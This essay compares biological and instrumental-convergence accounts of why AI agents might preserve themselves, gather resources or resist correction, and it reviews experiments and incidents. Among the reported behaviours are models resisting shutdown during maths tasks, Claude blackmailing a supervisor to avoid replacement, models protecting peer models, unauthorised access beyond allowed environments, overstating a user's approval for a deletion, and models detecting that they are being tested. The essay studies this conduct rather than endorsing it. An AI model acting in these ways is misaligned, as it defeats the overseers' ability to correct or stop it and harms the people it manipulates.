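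Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and doubts that existing accounts support the argument. For the task worth 1, promoting the goal could mean raising the chance of finishing from 0.7 to 1. It is less obvious that an agent whose goal is to act honestly promotes that goal by surviving longer.

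Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a limited version of convergence against Gallow and against Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). On one of Tarsney's definitions, a position gives an agent more power than another if it lets the agent bring about everything the other does, and more. Survival usually gives an agent more power than destruction in this sense, because a surviving agent can choose to do nothing, which has roughly the same effects as its destruction, and it can also act. So if surviving requires no sacrifice, many goals give an agent a reason to survive, and few give it a reason to prefer destruction.

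Most real choices involve trade-offs, which may make it impossible to say which option gives more power. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other two equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that likes two of the outcomes is certain to get one of them in the first position, but has only a 4/5 chance in the second. An agent that likes only one outcome has a 1/2 chance of getting it in the first position and a 3/5 chance in the second.

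Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts most about an agent with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because such power would serve almost any goal. It predicts much less about an agent among strong rivals, because seeking power there uses up resources and is risky. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals.

Given these arguments, we can reasonably expect convergence only when we know something about the agent and its situation. The calculation with p, q, V and c is more useful than the theorems because an experimenter can at least vary its inputs, though they are hard to estimate for a real model.

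### What the argument needs from an agent

The calculation requires an agent that can foresee the results of its actions, has a stake in later outcomes, and represents itself as something that people can stop. It doesn't involve selection, self-maintenance or feedback. An organism can have a purpose without meeting any of those requirements. *E. coli* maintains itself and swims towards food, but presumably doesn't represent itself as something that people can kill.

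Conversely, an agent can meet these requirements without having a purpose on the etiological or organizational account. The maze planner that calculates its route from a map has never learned anything and does not maintain itself. But if its map included the off switch and what the switch does, its plan for getting to the cheese could include keeping the switch out of reach.

Omohundro claims that the pressures apply to any architecture, including neural networks and theorem provers, but assumes that the system can to some extent model the future effects of its actions. This foresight matters when a threat is new, but trial and error can sometimes replace it when the threat recurs during training. If an avoidable shutdown often interrupted training episodes, Q-learning would lower the value estimates for actions that led to it, and the agent would learn to avoid those actions without foresight.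 In that case, the etiological account also predicts that the agent will avoid shutdown.

A system can do a task well without having a stake in later outcomes. An image classifier gains nothing from staying in use to label the next photograph. A language model that finishes its answer before anyone could switch it off has no reason to protect itself for the sake of that answer, though it might have a reason if it had a goal that depended on a later conversation.

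A system can also plan far ahead without representing itself as something people can stop. Unlike Omohundro's robot, an ordinary chess program searches only through chess moves, so planning better would not lead it to guard its plug. The plans that researchers found in the Sokoban agent likewise consist of squares and boxes. Language models, by contrast, are trained on a great deal of text about computers being switched off, and a model with access to a command line may be able to find the process that runs it. It would still have to connect that process with what it learned about shutdown, and it may not represent the end of one process as the end of itself.

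### The predictions side by side

| Account | Self-preservation | Resource acquisition | Resistance to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etiological | Where staying on, or something it reliably served, earned reward | Where gathering more than the task needed earned reward | Where evading correction earned reward; compliance where that did |
| Organizational, closure holds | With or without a task | As much as upkeep requires | Against corrections that threaten its existence |
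| Organizational, closure fails | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
| Feedback-control | If a threat registers as an error and the system can act on it | Until the shortage is gone | If the correction disturbs the target instead of resetting it |
| Instrumental convergence | If it helps a later outcome by more than it costs | If the extra resources help by more than they cost | If the correction would harm a later outcome and resisting is cheap enough |

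If a system resists people's attempts to stop it, that counts as both self-preservation and resistance to correction, so one experiment can be relevant to both columns. The accounts can also be right at the same time. For example, an agent might learn in training to correct errors and later use that ability to protect a task it expects to finish.

### Observations that would tell them apart

A useful test compares a pretrained model with the same model after reinforcement learning, running both in the same loop with the same tools. If the pretrained model already resists shutdown, the later reward did not create that behaviour, though the model may have learned it from people in its training text. If resistance appears only after reinforcement learning, the etiological account becomes more plausible, but so does instrumental convergence, because reinforcement learning can also make a model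 more persistent and better at planning.

Developers could distinguish the two explanations by training two copies of a model on equally hard tasks. Every interruption would reduce the first copy's reward, while developers would exclude interrupted episodes from the second copy's training. An etiological theorist should expect more resistance from the first copy. If both resisted equally when a shutdown threatened a task, and both could explain how the shutdown threatened it, foresight would be the better explanation.

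Experimenters can also vary what the agent stands to lose by telling it that the shutdown will come after the task is finished, or that another copy will take over the task. On the instrumental account, an agent whose only goal is the task should then stop resisting, because doing nothing is worth 1 and preventing the shutdown is worth only 0.9. A system that maintained itself like a cell should keep resisting. But a system might also keep resisting because it was repeating a habit, imitating a character in a story or pursuing some other unidentified goal, so resistance when the task is not at risk would not by itself show that the model had survival as a goal.

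Gradually changing the chance of shutdown would be more informative. If prevention always works and carries a penalty of 0.1, a goal-directed agent should stop resisting when that chance falls below 0.1. Real agents won't be that exact, but there is no reason to expect a habit to vary with the chance of shutdown at all.

A third test is to put the threat in an unfamiliar form. Suppose an agent that has learned to restart a faulty process finds a message saying that its cloud account will close in an hour. A narrow habit would lead it to restart things, like a frog snapping at a speck of dirt. A simple error-correcting system would do nothing until the account closed, when it would be too late. To open a second cloud account before the deadline, an agent would have to connect the message with its own future. That behavior would fit the instrumental account much better.

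The last variable is explicit permission to stop. If the user says only that the agent may stop, an agent whose goal is still to finish the task has the same reason as before to prevent a shutdown, since preventing it is worth 0.9 and accepting it 0.7. If the user says that stopping when asked counts as success, and the agent's goal is to do what the user wants, accepting the shutdown is worth 1. On the feedback-control account, such an instruction should reset the agent's target, provided the agent takes its target from the user. On the etiological account, whether the instruction works depends on whether training rewarded obedience to instructions of this kind. For a system with closure, permission should make no difference. An agent that kept resisting might have a goal that its user cannot change, or it might have misread the instruction, so experimenters would need to check that it could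 correctly state what it was allowed to do.

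## How trained models behave when survival, resources or correction are at stake

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed a case much like the test in which an agent finds out that its cloud account is about to close. According to the Chinese news report *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (凤凰网, 2026), a model working as a researcher's assistant inside the company read in a Slack conversation that a system update would shut down its own instance, the running copy of the model. It considered arranging its own restart, then dropped the idea. Instead it wrote handover notes, warned the researcher about the interruption and asked for an access key. Once it had the key, it moved itself to the new environment.

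The model had to connect other people's conversation with its own future, which a thermostat or a narrow habit could not do. It may have been protecting the work, since handover notes help whoever continues it, but moving to the new environment also kept the model running. The two goals coincide here, like the coin and the wall, so it is harder to tell which one the model had. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that the behaviour did not yet amount to misalignment, but that a model which prepares for its own shutdown could make other incidents more serious.

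A single case doesn't show how common such behaviour is. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports how often the model did something related. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of the model, it found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, or responses. In those cases the model was trying to finish what the user had asked for, not pursuing a goal of its own. But most completions probably involve no restriction that would hinder the model. If only one in a thousand did, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that the model worked around a tenth of the restrictions it met. To find out what models do when they meet an obstacle, researchers have to set up tests that include one.

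### Shutdown in the middle of a task

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the most comprehensive test of this kind, which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. They gave thirteen models maths problems, which each model had to request one at a time. Partway through, each model received a message that its next request would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

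In this test, the shutdown was certain and would leave the task unfinished, so an agent that cared only about the task should resist if resisting has little downside and is likely to work. Thorstad isn't surprised by the result either, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

Schlatter and colleagues then told the models in advance to allow the shutdown. GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted in only 2% of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. When they told Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task, the rate fell only to 67%. When they said that this instruction took priority over any other, it fell to 2%.

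Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, built a similar test in 2025 to find out why models resist. They used a stricter standard: a model counted as compliant only if it requested the next problem straight away, and not if it first tried to hand in its answers early. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several conditions.

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Runs in which it complied |
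|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| To allow a shutdown if one came | 84% |
| That allowing it came before every other instruction, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| To shut down after it had handed in its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs under each of the last three conditions. (Even if a model never resists in 1,000 runs, its true rate of resistance could still be as high as about 0.3%.)

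Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the original instructions were ambiguous, because the user had asked for two incompatible things, finished problems and a shutdown, without saying which mattered more. Gemini's written reasoning supports this. When it failed to comply, the reasoning cited a need to finish the task or at least save its work. In a third of the failures without a warning, and 89% of the much smaller number with one, the reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, in which case failing to comply would not quite be defiance.

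Palisade's researchers also think the resistance comes from something like a drive to complete tasks, and say they never attributed it to a wish to survive. But they note that even the strongest wording did not eliminate the resistance in every model. They also argue that finding a prompt that removes a behaviour already observed is not much of an achievement. They think it matters more how hard researchers had to look for the behaviour, and Palisade found this one on roughly its second attempt. This seems right, because a developer has to write instructions for a real agent before knowing which conflict the agent will run into.

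The ambiguity critique is also compatible with the instrumental explanation, which predicts that a model will prevent a shutdown when its task is unfinished, even if its reason for doing so disappears along with the task. The critique is evidence against a strong goal of surviving for its own sake, since replacement should have mattered most to a model with such a goal. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that has picked up something disgusting and drops it when asked. We can distinguish what the dog wants outright, which is to eat the thing, from what it wants given that someone has asked it not to.

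Thorstad gives further reasons not to infer too much from Palisade's results. They come from a single harmless task, and Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance. The last point holds only for the runs in which the models were told to allow the shutdown. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

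### A threat with no task to protect

Another experiment, which Anthropic published in 2025 as a study of "agentic misalignment", was set in a fictional company. As Thorstad recounts, Claude 4 could infer from the company's emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Models from other developers also took harmful actions in such scenarios.

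In one version, the researchers gave the models no explicit goal, and the emails said that the replacement system would have the same priorities as the current one, so an agent that cared only about its work had nothing to gain by resisting. Most models still resorted to blackmail. In the maths test, by contrast, resistance disappeared once the task was no longer at risk.

In their reasoning, some models barely considered the replacement, some asserted that self-preservation was critical, and some doubted that the new system would really have the same priorities. That doubt could restore the instrumental motive. Suppose a model thinks there is an even chance that its replacement will abandon the work. Doing nothing is then worth 0.5 on the earlier scale, while preventing the replacement for certain, at a loss of 0.1, is worth 0.9. Anthropic's researchers suspected a combination of a desire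 to survive, bad reasoning and distrust of the set-up, but could not tell how much each contributed. Explicit instructions not to do harm did not reliably stop the behaviour.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues later looked for the cause of the behaviour in Claude's training and considered three possibilities. Training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally encouraged it. The behaviour might have spread from training on other tasks, as sabotage did in MacDiarmid's experiment. Or safety training might not have covered situations like this, so that Claude behaved as it had learned to from reading text.

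They think the third is mainly responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations in which it had no tools. When they tracked models through reinforcement learning, alignment improved, even in a model that had received none of their new safety material. Tracking models this way is close to the proposed comparison between a pretrained model and the same model after training on reward. If Claude had learned to blackmail people from reward, the problem should have grown during that stage. The etiological account therefore gets little support for this behaviour in these models.

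### Acting out stories about machines

Kutasov and colleagues suggest that Claude took the prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. The text that models learn from includes plenty of science fiction about computers that fight their operators, as well as accounts of people who lie, bargain and plead when their lives are in danger. Post-training then teaches the model to play the character of a helpful assistant. When a situation is too unlike anything in post-training, the model may fall back on what it learned earlier about how an AI behaves.

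None of the three biological accounts supplies this explanation, because organisms such as bacteria do not acquire their behaviour from text. The etiological account comes closest, because it allows copies to inherit functions. The word "please", for example, might keep its function when a model learns it from people. But novelists keep writing about rebellious computers because readers enjoy them, not because rebellion has kept any computer running. Any function the model's threats inherited from those stories would be to make a good plot. On the etiological account, a model could therefore reproduce self-preserving behaviour that is not for self-preservation, though the behaviour could still do real harm if the model had access to real email.

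In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. This is one piece of evidence that the model was playing a part, because its safety training was about a character called Claude. A system that wanted to survive or finish its task would have no obvious reason to behave differently under another name.

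Kutasov and colleagues also took a model that had only learned to predict text and trained it further on fiction, written by another model, in which an AI behaves well. The stories were not about blackmail, but training on about 14 million tokens of them made the model misbehave significantly less in the tests. Training on a larger set, which combined stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Improvements of this kind lasted through later reinforcement learning.

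Training on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted a temptation very similar to those in three tests lowered the average rate of misbehaviour on them only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant explaining its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, reduced misbehaviour equally well. Examples of the right response to nearly the same situation should have been enough to replace a narrow habit, so the small improvement from the first set suggests that the model's general idea of its character mattered more.

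These results are still consistent with instrumental reasoning. A model that learns to care about honesty has more to lose by blackmailing someone, just as the agent in the earlier calculation lost 0.25 by disobeying. Better stories could have changed the model's values as well as the role it was playing, and it isn't clear that the two differ in a language model.

Imitation might also explain why models protect each other. Fortune (2026) describes University of California research on "peer preservation", in which models act to keep other models from being shut down. They did this more often when they knew about other models in the scenario. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned the behavior from human writing, in which people protect loved ones and even strangers, and also mention a general reluctance to harm other agents. A system that maintained only itself would have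 no reason to protect another model, and neither would an agent that cared only about its task, unless the other model could help with it.

But imitation can explain too much. People in books also sacrifice themselves, obey orders and face death calmly, so if models had all accepted shutdown, we could have said they learned this from people too. The explanation is testable only when we specify which features of a situation, such as the AI's name, lead a model to play which role.

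A model may also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on its blackmail scenarios and two similar ones. The company explained that the model often wrote that it was in a test, so its behaviour might not represent what it would do in a real emergency (quoted in Willison, 2025). In the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic also found signs inside the network that the model detected evaluations without mentioning it.

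After a recent cybersecurity incident involving an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe. It looked in training for the origin of the model's biased reasoning but could not find a single root cause. Developers may therefore be unable to explain what a model did, let alone predict it, even with complete access to the model's history.

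### Energy and access

In the blackmail scenarios, the model was an office assistant facing replacement. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) used a setting closer to biology. Its agents lived on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1, and an agent whose energy reached zero died. Agents could gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt described the world and the available actions but included no instruction to survive.

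In one experiment, two agents stood side by side with 20 units each and nothing to gather. In another, the researchers told an agent to fetch treasure, and the path to it went through lethal poison.

| Model | Attacked its neighbour | Shared energy | Obeyed despite the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
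| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |

When the path was safe, every model except GPT-4o-mini obeyed every time, so the poison clearly changed what some of them did. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that pretraining gives models survival-oriented habits. But an agent with a general drive to survive should both attack for energy and avoid the poison, and only GPT-4o usually did both. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed its neighbour half the time but walked into the poison whenever it was told to. Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly refused to enter the poison but gave its energy away. These results look more like separate responses to two scenes than like the pursuit of one goal.

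The percentages are all multiples of a sixth, so each model probably had only six trials per condition. When the prompt called the situation a game, GPT-4o's attacks fell from 83% to 17%, probably from five in six trials to one. With six trials per condition, a difference at least that large would arise about 8% of the time even if the wording had no effect. If the effect is real, it fits imitation, since a game calls for different behaviour from a fight for survival. But nobody really dies in a game, so the effect also fits an agent that reasons about what is at stake.

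The organizational account has nothing to say about these agents, because stealing energy protects only a simulated character, as dodging obstacles does in CoinRun.

The simulation also gives a little evidence about whether models gather more than they need. On a map with two rich patches of energy, GPT-4.1-mini agents stopped moving around once they had plenty, as we would expect from the feedback-control account if they were making up a shortage. GPT-4o agents kept exploring. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o-mini, most agents reproduced soon after reaching the required 150 units of energy, but a substantial minority built up much larger reserves first. Exploring and saving are not quite the same as hoarding, and a reserve is sensible when running out of energy means death.

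Outside simulations, models seem to take access more often than any other resource. Besides the assistant that prepared for its shutdown, 凤凰网 reports two more cases from OpenAI. One model reached a server for the company's internal chip designs during an evaluation, and another copied source code from a protected environment during reinforcement learning. In one of thousands of trials by an outside tester, Fable 5.1 read files outside the environment it was meant to stay in. Anthropic rates that incident as minor because the model used the information for its task, hid nothing and changed nothing outside the evaluation. In another case, Fable 5.1 overstated a user's approval for deleting a job, and the deletion would free computing power that an experiment needed.

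Most of this could be either instrumental reasoning or a habit of using whatever is available, but Anthropic can trace one type of unauthorised access to training. Some of Fable 5.1's training environments had accidentally rewarded it, and the model then tried it in environments outside its training. Anthropic removed the faulty environments from later runs. This is the etiological account's clearest success among these cases, because the developers knew what they had rewarded and the behaviour followed from it.

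There is still much less evidence on resources than on shutdown. The company incidents were not controlled experiments, since nobody varied how useful the extra access would be or what the model would have to give up to get it. The simulated agents needed energy to continue at all. A better experiment would offer an agent more money or computing power than its task could require and test whether it takes less when the surplus is useless.

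### A wrong goal or no goal

If a model does something harmful, it may be pursuing the wrong goal, or it may just be behaving erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, try to measure how much of each there is. They give a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one. Variance is how much its results differ from one another. "Error-incoherence" is variance's share of the error. It is 0 if the model always gives the same wrong answer, and 1 if its answers vary but average out to the right one.

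We can apply this measure to shutdown, although the study does not. We score a run as 1 if the model resists and 0 if it complies, and assume that it should comply. If it resists in a fraction p of runs, the mean squared error is p, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p). The incoherent share, which is the variance divided by the mean squared error, is then 1 − p. For Grok 4 that would be 28% when it resisted in 72% of runs, and 98% when the strongest instruction had reduced resistance to 2%. Because the measure reflects how consistent a behaviour is and not whether it was deliberate, any rare behaviour counts as mostly incoherent, even if the model reasons carefully towards it each time.

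Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. For programming, they recorded which checks the finished code passed, so a model that reached the same result by different routes did not count as incoherent. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from scatter. Question difficulty alone does not explain this, because even on a single question, a model's longer answers were more scattered than its shorter ones, though about equally accurate on average.

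Larger models did not consistently solve the problem. Within the Qwen3 family, they were more coherent on easy questions but, if anything, less coherent on the hardest ones. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a curved surface step by step. As they made these networks larger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

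The feedback-control account suggests why long tasks are a problem. Suppose each step adds a random error with variance v. If nothing corrects the errors, the variance after 100 steps is 100v. If the system removes half of its current deviation before each new error, the variance never exceeds about 1.33v. Averaging several attempts also reduces variance, as Hägele and colleagues confirmed with o4-mini, but it can't undo an action the agent has already taken, such as sending an email. An agent that stays coherent over a long task therefore probably has some way of correcting its errors as it goes.

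When the researchers repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it gave a different response in nearly every sample. We would expect more consistency from a model with a stable preference for staying on. But answering a question about disconnection differs from facing it, and the high rates in Palisade's test show that models can be very consistent once they have a task to finish.

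The study is weaker evidence against wrong goals in general. Someone who gets a chemistry question wrong is usually not pursuing some other goal, and the researchers thought training had rewarded the right thing on the tasks they used. Hägele and colleagues worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting errors will come to dominate as models improve and other errors shrink. Training did reward the wrong thing in the models that learned to cheat on programming tests.

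An agent can also start with the right goal and later lose it. *Technical Report* (2025), on goal drift in language-model agents, describes how to measure this in simulated share trading. The agent has an assigned goal and can buy shares that fit it or shares that fit a competing goal. It drifts through action if it buys the competing shares, or saves money that it should be investing in the right ones. In some versions, the agent first has to pursue the competing goal for a while as a means to its own. It drifts through inaction if it then fails to sell the shares it bought during that phase.

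The two kinds of drift suggest different explanations. An agent that keeps buying the wrong shares may have adopted the competing goal, while one that only fails to sell them may have no new goal and may just not have noticed that the earlier phase is over. We might not be able to tell the two agents apart just from what they owned at the end. Similarly, an agent that acquires a server for a task and never gives it back could be hoarding it or could have forgotten to return it.

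### Which explanation each result supports

The table lists the main results alongside the observations that would distinguish between the accounts. "Task goal" covers any explanation in which the model is trying to finish its work and would stop resisting if the work were safe.

| Result | Fits | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Models resist shutdown partway through maths problems | Trained habit of finishing, error correction, instrumental reasoning | None of these |
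| Resistance stops once the answers are in | The same three | Survival as a goal of its own |
| A clear instruction almost ends resistance | The same three, if the goal comes from the user | A fixed goal that users cannot change |
| An assistant prepares for a shutdown it read about | Instrumental reasoning | Simple error correction, narrow habit |
| Models blackmail although a replacement has the same priorities | Imitation, a survival goal, or distrust of the emails | A task goal, if the model believed the emails |
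| Misbehaviour depends on the AI's name | Imitation | A survival goal or a task goal alone |
| Models protect other models | Imitation, concern for others | Self-maintenance |
| Unauthorised access spreads from tasks that rewarded it | Etiological account | Imitation alone |

The maths test cannot separate the three explanations in its first row because the user had asked the model to finish the problems, training rewards that kind of behaviour, and staying on let the model finish. Palisade and DeepMind also told the models that shutdown was certain, so their tests don't show whether the models would resist less if shutdown were less likely, as they should if they were weighing the risk.
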